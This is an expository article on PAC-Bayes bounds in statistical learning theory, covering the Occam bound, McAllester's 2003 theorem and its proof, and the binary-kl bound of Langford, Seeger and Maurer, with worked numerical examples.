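# The PAC-Bayes bounds of McAllester and Catoni, and their use for randomised predictors and neural networks

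## Guarantees for predictors drawn at random

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits the error of randomly drawn predictors on new data. The learner uses its training examples to choose a probability distribution over candidate predictors, then draws a candidate from that distribution each time it makes a prediction. The limit is the average error on the training examples plus a term that grows as the learner's distribution moves away from another one, fixed before the data arrived. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions, which resemble the prior and posterior of Bayesian statistics.

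John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds over the next two years, and Olivier Catoni developed a second family, collected in a 2007 monograph. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) attributes the recent surge of interest in these bounds partly to their success with neural networks.

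### Why training error misleads

Suppose that examples come from an unknown distribution D. A predictor h, also called a hypothesis, maps an input to a label, and a loss between 0 and 1 scores each prediction. The true risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from D, and the empirical risk r(h) is the average loss of h on the n training examples. In classification, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so R(h) is the error rate on new data and r(h) is the training error. We want to know R(h), but we can compute only r(h) because D is unknown.

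If the learner fixes h before collecting the data, r(h) is an unbiased estimate of R(h), because any new example could equally have been in the training set. If the learner uses the sample to choose h, new examples are no longer interchangeable with training examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck and be chosen.

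His extreme case is a learner that must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n random draws from them, and its candidates include every table that assigns "even" or "odd" to each ID number. The learner can therefore always find a table with zero training error. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the table's predictions for the rest are no better than chance, so its expected true error is at least 1/4, whatever n is.

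For a single predictor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality controls the gap. Its core is a bound on an exponential average: for every t > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{tn(R(h)-r(h))} \le e^{nt^2/8},$$

where the expectation runs over random training samples S. Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ) turns this into a statement about probabilities. The chance that R(h) exceeds r(h) by more than s is at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). The best choice is t = 4s, which gives exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

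$$R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square root comes from that last step, because the gap s is squared in the exponent. Halving the margin therefore takes four times the data. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.048, so a training error of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.248. Testing a finished predictor on 1,000 held-out examples would give the same margin.

The 99% here describes the sampling procedure. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, warns that a guarantee made before sampling does not by itself entail that a particular predictor with a low training error probably has a low true error. That conclusion requires a further step, such as R. A. Fisher's argument that either the two errors are close or something exceptional has happened. The caution applies to both PAC-Bayes bounds and Hoeffding's inequality.

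### A price for each predictor

To cover a predictor chosen from the data, the guarantee has to hold for all candidates at once. If there are countably many, a union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The learner treats δ as a budget and divides it among the candidates before seeing any data. Each h receives a share P(h)δ, where the numbers P(h) are non-negative and add up to at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each h with its own share gives total failure probability at most Σ P(h)δ ≤ δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h simultaneously,

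$$R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, presents this result, which others call the Occam bound, as perhaps the simplest PAC-Bayesian theorem. He interprets the logarithm of 1/P(h) as the description length of h. A rule that takes k bits to write down can have prior weight 2^−k, which adds k ln 2 to the numerator.

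A predictor described in 20 bits is one of about a million equally weighted candidates, so ln 1/P(h) = 20 × 0.693 = 13.86. At 99% confidence, ln 1/δ = 4.61. With n = 1,000 the margin is √(18.47/2,000) = 0.096, and a training error of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.296. This margin is only about twice that for a single rule fixed in advance, but it grows with the length of the description. At the same training error, the bound reaches 1 and becomes vacuous at about 1,840 bits, or some 57 parameters stored at 32 bits each. The birthday learner's tables take 2n bits, so its margin is at least √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 for every n. The resulting bound is consistent with a true error of 1/4 or more, but is too loose to be of much use.

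Langford (2005) proved that the Occam bound cannot be improved without extra information. The bound is still wasteful when many candidates behave alike. If a thousand rules have nearly the same training error, it includes the full penalty for singling one out, although the data give the learner no reason to prefer that one.

### From a point to a distribution

The weighted union bound fails when predictors have real-valued parameters, like the slope of a line or the weights of a neural network. A continuous prior, such as a Gaussian, gives each parameter value probability zero, so ln 1/P(h) is infinite for every h, and the sum over candidates has uncountably many terms. Rounding the parameters to finite precision makes the argument work again, but every stored bit then adds to the bound.

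PAC-Bayes theory replaces the point by a distribution Q, which can give positive probability to a whole region. The randomised predictor, or Gibbs classifier, draws a new h from Q for each prediction. Its true risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over h drawn from Q, and its empirical risk r(Q) is the same average of r(h). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P takes the place of ln 1/P(h):

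$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q} \ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)},$$

where Q(h) and P(h) are densities in the continuous case. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set that has none under P. It is also asymmetric, so it is no distance in the geometric sense.

If the class is countable and Q puts all its mass on one h, the divergence is exactly ln 1/P(h), the complexity term in the Occam bound. Spreading Q out makes it smaller. Suppose Q is uniform over 1,024 rules of 20 bits each, so that each has prior probability 2^−20. Every ratio Q(h)/P(h) is then 2^−10/2^−20 = 2^10, and the divergence is 10 ln 2 = 6.93, compared with 13.86 for a single rule. The divergence is smaller because Q narrows a million rules down to a thousand rather than to one. McAllester expected the gain over the Occam bound to be largest where exponentially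 many models have similar training errors, as in mixtures of decision trees.

For parameters in d dimensions the usual choice is Gaussian. If P has centre w₀ and variance σ² in every direction, and Q has centre w and variance s², then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1\right).$$

The left-hand term comes from moving the centre, and the rest comes from changing the width. With one parameter, a prior of centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and a posterior of centre 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 + 1.81 = 2.31. Narrowing the posterior to a standard deviation of 0.01 raises it to 4.61. Each further tenfold narrowing adds about ln 10 = 2.30, the same amount that one more decimal digit adds in the Occam bound. As the width shrinks to zero, the posterior approaches a single point and the divergence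 goes to infinity.

If Q keeps the prior's unit variance, its divergence from the prior is half the squared distance between their centres. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, uses this case to connect the theory with the common practice of penalising large weights. For example, if ten weights each move by √2 from the prior's centre, the squared distance is 20 and the divergence is 10. This divergence, with 1,000 training examples, an empirical risk of 0.2 and 99% confidence, gives a convenient standard case for comparing bounds.

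*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the divergence does not change when the same invertible change of variables is applied to both P and Q. Parameter counts and measures of how wiggly a curve looks lack this invariance.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had an earlier way to handle infinite classes. They counted the different ways a class can label a finite sample, and derived a measure of the whole class's complexity, the VC dimension. Seldin compares this to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, whatever they eat, whereas under a PAC-Bayes bound they pay at the exit for what they took. The bound's complexity term depends on the divergence of Q from P, which is zero if the learner leaves Q equal to P.

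### The change-of-measure inequality

What remains is to find a substitute for the union bound that works for distributions. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each hypothesis. For all distributions Q and P,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q} f(h) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, e^{f(h)}.$$

The proof, in the form Seldin gives it, takes three lines. Multiply and divide by Q/P inside a logarithm, then use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

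$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q f &= \mathbb{E}_Q \ln\left(\frac{Q}{P}\cdot e^{f}\cdot\frac{P}{Q}\right) = \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \mathbb{E}_Q \ln\left(e^{f}\,\frac{P}{Q}\right)\\
&\le \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\left(e^{f}\,\frac{P}{Q}\right)\\
&\le \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\, e^{f}.
\end{aligned}$$

(The last line is an equality when Q covers everything that P covers. If the divergence is infinite there is nothing to prove.)

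The two sides of the inequality can be equal, as a case with two hypotheses shows. Let P give each hypothesis probability 1/2, and let f be 0 on one and ln 3 on the other. The average of e^f under P is 2, and its logarithm is 0.693. If Q gives the hypotheses probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the left side is 0.824, and the right side is 0.131 + 0.693 = 0.824. In general, equality holds when Q is proportional to P times e^f. This is why the Gibbs posteriors, which minimise these bounds, have an exponential form.

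Nothing in the inequality is random. Chance comes in when f also depends on the training sample, for instance through the gap between true and empirical risk. The average of e^f under P is then a single random number, the same for every Q, and Markov's inequality applied to that one number gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q} f \le \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{f}}{\delta}.$$

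So one application of Markov's inequality replaces infinitely many. Van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) therefore describes the method as a continuous version of the union bound. McAllester's and Catoni's proofs both use this method, with different functions f. McAllester derived his version of the inequality at greater length, by solving a constrained maximisation problem.

### Priors without belief, and what the theorems do assume

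In Bayesian inference, the prior is part of a model of how the data arise, and the posterior follows from it by Bayes' rule. If the model is wrong, the conclusions may be wrong too. A PAC-Bayes prior divides the allowed probability of failure among the predictors, and van Erven remarks that it need not reflect anyone's beliefs. The guarantee covers any posterior the learner chooses after seeing the data, including the one given by Bayes' rule, though a different posterior typically minimises the bound.

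In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) wanted a prior that could encode knowledge about the problem while the guarantee held for every data distribution. A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser but no less valid. If the learner in the 20-bit example had given the same rule a prior weight of 2^−200, the bound would have been 0.468 instead of 0.296.

The basic theorems assume that the examples are independent, that they all come from one distribution, and that the new data come from that distribution too. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where a bound computed from the newspaper would mean little. Researchers disagree about how often real data meet these assumptions. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks they may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is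 more sceptical. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) relaxes the independence assumption but keeps the other two. It extends PAC-Bayes bounds to processes that restart from time to time, and requires only that the stretches of data between restarts be independent of one another.

These bounds require a bounded loss. If the loss ranges up to C instead of 1, Hoeffding's margin is C times as large. Squared error and the logarithmic loss of language models have no upper limit, so a common remedy is to truncate them at a chosen maximum. The guarantee then applies to the truncated loss. Alquier surveys extensions to unbounded losses that satisfy other conditions.

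Finally, the prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The proof uses this independence to swap the average over P with the average over samples. Suppose the birthday learner instead chose its prior after seeing the data, putting all the mass on the table that fits them perfectly. The divergence and the training error would both be zero, and with n = 1,000 the formula would give a bound of 0.048 for a predictor whose expected error is at least 0.25. A learner may still build its prior from other examples, provided that it computes the empirical risk in the bound on data not used to choose the prior.

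## McAllester's theorem and its square root

PAC-Bayes theory began as an attempt to explain why Bayesian methods predict well. The evidence for a Bayesian model is the probability of the observed data under that model, averaged over the prior on its parameters. David MacKay had suggested that evidence is linked to accuracy on new data. According to Shawe-Taylor's *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2010), the first formal link appeared in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997).

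In classification without label noise, the version space is the set of parameter settings that label every training example correctly. The likelihood is 1 inside the version space and 0 outside, so the evidence is the version space's prior probability. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson bounded the error on new data in terms of the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space. If the sphere is large, the parameters can shift some way in any direction without causing a training mistake. Their bound also depended on the number of dimensions.

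Their proof used "luckiness", a measure of complexity that depends on both the predictor and the training sample. Herbrich and Graepel, in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, quote the pair as conceding that a Bayesian might call luckiness "just a complicated way of encoding a prior". McAllester put the prior into the theorem explicitly, with a guarantee that holds even if the prior is wrong. This mattered in practice because Bayesian methods tended to overfit when their assumptions failed, as in experiments by Michael Kearns and colleagues that McAllester cites.

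Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, describes the result as using two sets of assumptions. The learner constructs the classifier using Bayesian assumptions, which are its best guess about the data. The guarantee depends only on the PAC assumption that the examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

### Which theorem is McAllester's

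Several different results are called "McAllester's bound". *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, which appeared at the COLT conference in 1998 and in a journal in 1999, contains the Occam bound for countable classes and a theorem about sets. In the set theorem, the learner uses the data to pick a set U of predictors, then draws from the prior restricted to U and rescaled to total 1. The posterior density on U is P(h)/P(U), so the divergence KL(Q,P) is exactly ln 1/P(U). For example, the uniform distribution over 1,024 rules of 20 bits each has a divergence of 6.93. The theorem also covers predictors with real-valued parameters, because a set can have positive prior probability even if each of its members has none. McAllester offered the theorem as an alternative to the VC dimension for such classes.

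Herbrich and Graepel restate the set theorem for the case where every predictor in U fits the training data perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all such sets U at once,

$$R(Q_U) \le \frac{1}{n}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + 2\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right),$$

where Q_U is the rescaled prior on U. There is no square root here.

They applied this bound to linear classifiers, which split the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. Suppose every training example lies on the correct side, at an angle of at least 30° from the boundary. The learner can then tilt the boundary by anything less than 30° without misclassifying any of them, and U is the set of all these tilted classifiers. With a uniform prior over directions in ten dimensions, ln 1/P(U) is at most about 20.8. A majority vote over U agrees with the classifier at its centre, and errs at most twice as often as a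 random draw from U. So for 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the central classifier has a true error of at most 2 × (20.8 + 13.8 + 4.6 + 1)/1,000 ≈ 0.08. U is similar to the sphere used in 1997, but its size is now measured by the prior.

McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, removed the restriction to rescaled priors and allowed any posterior. By his later description, the complexity term was approximately

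$$\sum_i Q_i\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Q_i/P_i)}{2n}},$$

with a separate square root for each predictor, and he then used Jensen's inequality to move the average inside the root, where it becomes the KL divergence. The 2003 journal version of that paper reaches the KL divergence directly. McAllester credits Robert Schapire with the idea that made this possible, which was to bound the average squared gap between true and empirical risk instead of the average gap.

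A citation to "McAllester 1999" is ambiguous because the journal version of the 1998 paper and the conference paper on model averaging both date from that year. Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor (2005), in *PAC-Bayesian Compression Bounds on the Prediction Error of Learning Algorithms for Classification*, cite the 1998 paper for the framework and a 1999 one for the use of KL divergence. Seeger attributes a sharper version, stated in terms of the binary kl, to McAllester (1999). Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, uses the name "McAllester's bound" for a variant with slightly better constants than the 2003 theorem. These differences hardly matter for the theory, but they change the numerical values of the bound.

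### The 2003 bound

Fix a prior P, a confidence parameter δ and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

$$R(Q) \le r(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

For the standard case, with n = 1,000, r(Q) = 0.2, KL(Q,P) = 10 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 10 + 4.61 + 6.91 + 2 = 23.51. Dividing by 1,999 gives 0.01176, whose square root is 0.108. The randomised predictor therefore has a true risk of at most 0.308, with 99% confidence.

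The divergence makes up less than half of that numerator and is the only part that depends on what the learner did with the data. The 4.61 comes from the 99% confidence level. Reducing the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 9.21 to the numerator and raises the bound only to 0.328. The remaining 8.91, from ln n + 2, has no counterpart in the Occam bound. A learner that ignores its data and leaves Q equal to P gets a complexity term of 0.082, compared with 0.048 from Hoeffding's inequality for a predictor fixed in advance.

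The guarantee covers the average true risk over draws from Q, so a single predictor drawn from Q may do much worse than 0.308. The probability of drawing one with a true risk of 0.617 or more is at most one half, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.308.

### The proof

Write Δ(h) for the absolute gap between R(h) and r(h). For a predictor fixed before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality applied in both directions gives

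$$\Pr(\Delta(h) \ge x) \le 2e^{-2nx^2}.$$

McAllester turns this into a bound on an exponential moment, the average of an exponential of the squared gap. The worst case is a distribution of Δ whose tail is as heavy as Hoeffding's inequality allows at every x. Differentiating the tail gives the density 8nx exp(−2nx²), and so

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{(2n-1)\Delta(h)^2} \le \int_0^\infty e^{(2n-1)x^2}\, 8nx\, e^{-2nx^2}\,dx = \int_0^\infty 8nx\, e^{-x^2}\,dx = 4n.$$

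(The density integrates to 2, because the tail bound equals 2 at x = 0. The excess can only increase the result, and a more careful calculation gives 4n − 1.)

This holds for each h separately, so it also holds on average over h drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, the two averages can trade places. The quantity 𝔼_P exp((2n − 1)Δ²) is then a non-negative random number, determined by the sample, with mean at most 4n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

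$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, e^{(2n-1)\Delta(h)^2} \le \frac{4n}{\delta}.$$

Everything after this point is deterministic. Take a sample for which the last inequality holds, and put f(h) = (2n − 1)Δ(h)² into the change-of-measure inequality. For every Q,

$$(2n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\Delta(h)^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln\frac{4n}{\delta}.$$

By Jensen's inequality the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

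$$R(Q) - r(Q) \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\Delta(h) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\Delta(h)^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}{2n-1}}.$$

McAllester rounds ln 4 = 1.39 up to 2, which gives the theorem. The rounding costs about 0.001 in the standard case.

Because Δ is an absolute value, the same proof also limits how far the true risk can fall below the empirical risk. In the standard case, R(Q) lies between 0.092 and 0.308 with 99% confidence.

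The 2n − 1 and the ln n both come from the choice of exponent. If the exponent is βΔ² for some β below 2n, the same integral gives a moment of 4n/(2n − β), which becomes infinite at β = 2n. McAllester's choice of β = 2n − 1 makes the moment 4n. With β = n the moment is 4 for every sample size, so the ln n disappears, but the denominator falls from 2n − 1 to n and the bound in the standard case rises to 0.326. An intermediate value of β = 1,900 gives 0.298, which is better than either. The learner has to fix β before seeing the data, and McAllester's choice is nearly optimal when the divergence is large.

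### One sample, every posterior

The single use of Markov's inequality covers every posterior Q, so the learner can compute the bound for a thousand candidates, keep the one with the smallest bound, and report that bound without correcting for the number tried.

The search need not be thorough either. McAllester makes this point by comparing the Occam bound with a 1991 result of Andrew Barron. Barron's theorem bounds the expected error of the predictor that minimises training error plus a complexity term, but the bound depends on the true errors of the candidates. The learner does not know these errors, so it cannot compute the bound for the predictor it has chosen. The theorem also does not cover a predictor found by an incomplete search. A PAC-Bayes bound contains only quantities that the learner can calculate or estimate from the training sample, and it applies to any Q, including the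 output of an optimiser that stopped early or got stuck. Neural network training is the obvious example of an incomplete search, since nobody can search the parameters exhaustively.

### Where the square root comes from

Losses between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n independent losses has a variance of at most 1/(4n). A normal distribution with this largest possible variance, 1/(4n), has a tail that falls off like exp(−2ns²) at distance s from its mean, which is the same rate that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the training error.

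The probability that a normal variable lands z standard deviations above its mean is roughly exp(−z²/2). Its logarithm grows with the square of the deviation. KL divergence is the average of a log ratio of probabilities, so it belongs on the same scale as z²/2, and a divergence of K corresponds to a deviation of about √(2K) standard deviations. Each standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n), and multiplying the two gives

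$$\sqrt{2K}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{K}{2n}},$$

which is McAllester's complexity term without the confidence level and the logarithm of n.

An example shows that the square root is more than an artefact of the proof. Take 22,000 worthless rules that guess labels independently of one another, each with a true error of 0.5. Picking one of them gives a divergence of ln 22,000 ≈ 10. On 1,000 training examples, the training error of each rule has a standard deviation of 0.0158, and the lowest of the 22,000 training errors will typically be about four standard deviations below 0.5, near 0.436. Selection alone therefore produces a gap of about 0.064 between training error and true error. With only the divergence under the square root, the bound on this gap would be √(10/2,000) ≈ 0.071, so there is little room to improve on the square root for error rates near one half. The rest of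 the 0.108 in the standard case comes from the confidence requirement and the generality of the theorem.

### When many predictors fit equally well

For a single predictor from a countable class, McAllester's theorem is slightly worse than the Occam bound. With ln 1/P(h) = 10 in the standard case, the Occam bound gives 0.285 and McAllester's theorem gives 0.308. The two bounds converge as the description gets longer or the sample larger, because ln n grows slowly.

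Randomising improves the bound only if the learner spreads Q widely enough to reduce the divergence by more than ln n + 2. With 1,000 examples, a uniform posterior has to cover about 7,400 equally likely rules. The posterior over 1,024 rules of 20 bits has half the divergence of a single rule, but its bound is 0.301, compared with an Occam bound of 0.296 for one of the rules.

The gain is large when the rules are long and most of their details are irrelevant. Suppose a rule takes 200 bits to write down, but 180 of them have almost no effect on its training error of 0.2. The Occam bound for any single such rule is 0.468. A posterior that fixes the 20 important bits and leaves the other 180 random has a divergence of 20 ln 2 = 13.86, and McAllester's bound for it is 0.317. This bound is lower because the divergence counts only the 20 fixed bits, whereas the Occam bound counts all 200.

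The mixtures of decision trees that McAllester had in mind are of this kind. A common way to build a decision tree is to grow one that is too large and then prune it. Many of the possible prunings fit about equally well, so a weighted mixture of them is an alternative to choosing one. Another example was language models for speech recognition, which combined the statistics of three-word sequences, pairs and single words. A more compact model, whose structure was chosen to minimise description length, performed quite badly. These systems average their component models instead of drawing one at random. McAllester thought that averaging should do even better, but left proving a better guarantee as an open problem.

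### How the complexity term scales

The table gives the amount that the theorem adds to the empirical risk at 99% confidence.

| KL(Q,P) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.712 | 0.225 | 0.071 |

When the divergence is large, the term depends mainly on the ratio of divergence to sample size. Increasing the divergence from 100 to 1,000 and the sample size from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves the term almost unchanged (0.238 and 0.225). At a fixed divergence, ten times the data shrinks the term by a factor of about three, or √10. When the divergence is small, the other terms dominate, so the first two rows of the table are similar.

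The table also shows how far a posterior can move from the prior before the guarantee stops being useful. With 1,000 examples and a training error of 0.2, the bound reaches 0.5, the error rate of random guessing between two classes, at a divergence of about 166. At about 1,266 it reaches 1 and becomes vacuous. A neural network with a million weights would reach a divergence of 1,266 if each weight contributed about 0.0013. For such a model, a useful bound requires either far more data or a posterior that stays very close to the prior in almost every direction.

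### Waste near zero training error

Nothing in McAllester's complexity term depends on the training error. If the empirical risk in the standard case were 0 instead of 0.2, the theorem would still add 0.108. Yet the 1998 theorem for sets of perfect predictors, with ln 1/P(U) = 10 and the same n and δ, gives

$$\frac{10 + 13.82 + 4.61 + 1}{1{,}000} = 0.029.$$

McAllester's 2003 theorem would need about 15,000 examples to get down to 0.029.

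The loss occurs in the first step of the proof, Hoeffding's inequality. A fixed predictor with a true error of 0.1 has probability 0.9 to the power 1,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, of making no mistake on 1,000 independent examples. Hoeffding's bound on this probability is exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.1²) = exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 37 orders of magnitude larger.

A predictor with true error p makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−np). The exponent is proportional to p rather than p², so solving for p involves no square root. If a predictor fixed in advance makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, its true error is at most ln(100)/1,000 = 0.0046 at 99% confidence, about a tenth of Hoeffding's bound of 0.048.

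The difference comes from the variance of the loss. A predictor that errs with probability p has a loss with variance p(1 − p), which Hoeffding's inequality replaces with its maximum, 1/4. This loses little at p = 0.2, where the variance is 0.16. At p = 0.01 the variance is 0.0099, and the standard deviation is about a fifth of its maximum, 1/2. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are in this range, so the squared gap Δ² is a poor exponent for them. Replacing it with the binary kl between empirical and true risk makes the exponent adapt to the size of the error.

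## The binary relative entropy bound of Langford, Seeger and Maurer

The binary kl measures how different two coins are. For coins with success probabilities q and p,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The binary relative entropy kl(q,p) is zero when q = p and grows as p moves away from q. Its use in learning theory comes from the Chernoff bound. If a predictor has true error p, then for any q below p, the probability that its error on n examples is q or less is at most exp(−n kl(q,p)). At q = 0 this bound is exact, because it equals (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of making no mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality was off by 37 orders of magnitude in that case. For a predictor fixed in advance, with a training error of 0.2 on 1,000 examples, the Chernoff bound lowers the 99% upper limit on the true error from Hoeffding's 0.248 to 0.240.

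The PAC-Bayes version has the same form. Fix a prior P, a confidence parameter δ and a loss between 0 and 1, and let n be at least 8. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(Q),R(Q)\big) \le K, \qquad K = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Alquier remarks that many later PAC-Bayes bounds follow from it.

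### Who proved what

John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the bound in a 2001 technical report, *Bounds for Averaging Classifiers*. Their version had ln((n+1)/δ) where the one above has ln(2√n/δ). Seeger attributes the improvement over McAllester's theorem to using binomial tails instead of Hoeffding's inequality. The report is easy to confuse with *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, which the two wrote with Nimrod Megiddo in the same year. That paper still uses McAllester's square root.

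In 2002 Seeger published a much shorter proof based on convex duality, which underlies the change-of-measure inequality. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005), Langford credits the tighter bound to the 2001 report and the simpler proof to Seeger.

The constant 2√n comes from Andreas Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) and roughly halves the logarithmic term. In the standard case, the term falls from ln(n + 1) = 6.91 to ln(2√n) = 4.15, which lowers the limit on the true risk from 0.291 to 0.284. Maurer called the improvement "not spectacular", but pointed out that it looks better in terms of confidence. With 10,000 examples, the failure probability of the same bound drops from 1 in 100 under an earlier version to less than 1 in 10,000.

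### The proof in outline

The proof follows the same steps as McAllester's, with n kl(r(h), R(h)) in place of the squared gap. It needs an upper bound on the average of exp(n kl(r(h), R(h))) over training samples, for a fixed predictor h.

Suppose first that the loss is 0 or 1, and write p for R(h). The probability of k mistakes is the binomial coefficient times pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. When h makes k mistakes, the exponential equals

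$$e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n,\,p)} = \frac{(k/n)^k(1-k/n)^{n-k}}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}.$$

Multiplying the two cancels every p, and the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(h),R(h))} = \sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The sum depends only on n, so a predictor with a true error of 0.01 has the same average as one with a true error of 0.4. (Predictors that are always right or always wrong have an average of 1.) This is why the bound adapts to the size of the error.

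Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly k heads in n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability k/n. None of the n + 1 terms exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n + 1. Dekel and Dvijotham (2011) give this argument, which yields the older constant, in *PAC-Bayes Analysis*. But most of the terms are far below 1. For example, the probability of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 fair flips is only 0.025. Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to show that the middle terms add up to about √(πn/2). The terms for k = 0 and k = n add 1 each, and the total is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. With 1,000 examples, his more precise limit on the sum is 41.6, compared with 63.2 for 2√n, but using it would lower the final bound by only about 0.001.

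The limit of 2√n also holds for losses that take any value between 0 and 1. The exponential is a convex function of the n losses, so replacing each loss by a coin flip with values 0 and 1 and the same mean can only increase the exponential's average.

As in McAllester's proof, Markov's inequality and the change-of-measure inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\mathrm{kl}\big(r(h),R(h)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

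The binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so by Jensen's inequality kl(r(Q), R(Q)) is at most the average on the left. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) generalises this argument to any convex function that compares the empirical risk with the true risk. Each choice of function gives a different bound, and the main task is to control the exponential average. Catoni's bound comes from another such function.

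Removing the remaining logarithm of n would take a different kind of proof, because Maurer proved that the exponential average is at least √n for 0/1 losses. Other bounds remove the logarithm or reduce it to ln ln n, but they multiply the KL divergence by a constant above 1. Maurer argued that this loosens the bound overall if the divergence grows faster than ln n, which he considered the usual case in machine learning.

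### Turning the bound into a number

The theorem bounds the kl between the two risks, but we want a bound on R(Q). *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes this step as inverting the divergence in its second argument while holding the first fixed. The bound on R(Q) is then the largest p for which kl(r(Q), p) is at most K.

No formula for this inverse is known, but it is easy to compute. For p above r(Q), the kl increases from zero, so there is only one crossing point. Seldin recommends binary search, and Seeger used Newton's method.

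In the standard case the numerator is 10 + ln(6,325) = 18.75, so K = 0.01875. The answer lies between 0.2 and 1. At the midpoint, kl(0.2, 0.6) = 0.335, which is too large. The next two midpoints, 0.4 and 0.3, give 0.092 and 0.026, which are also too large. At 0.25 the kl is 0.007, which is too small, so the answer is between 0.25 and 0.3. Further halvings bring it to 0.284. Ten halvings in total are enough to find it to within 0.001.

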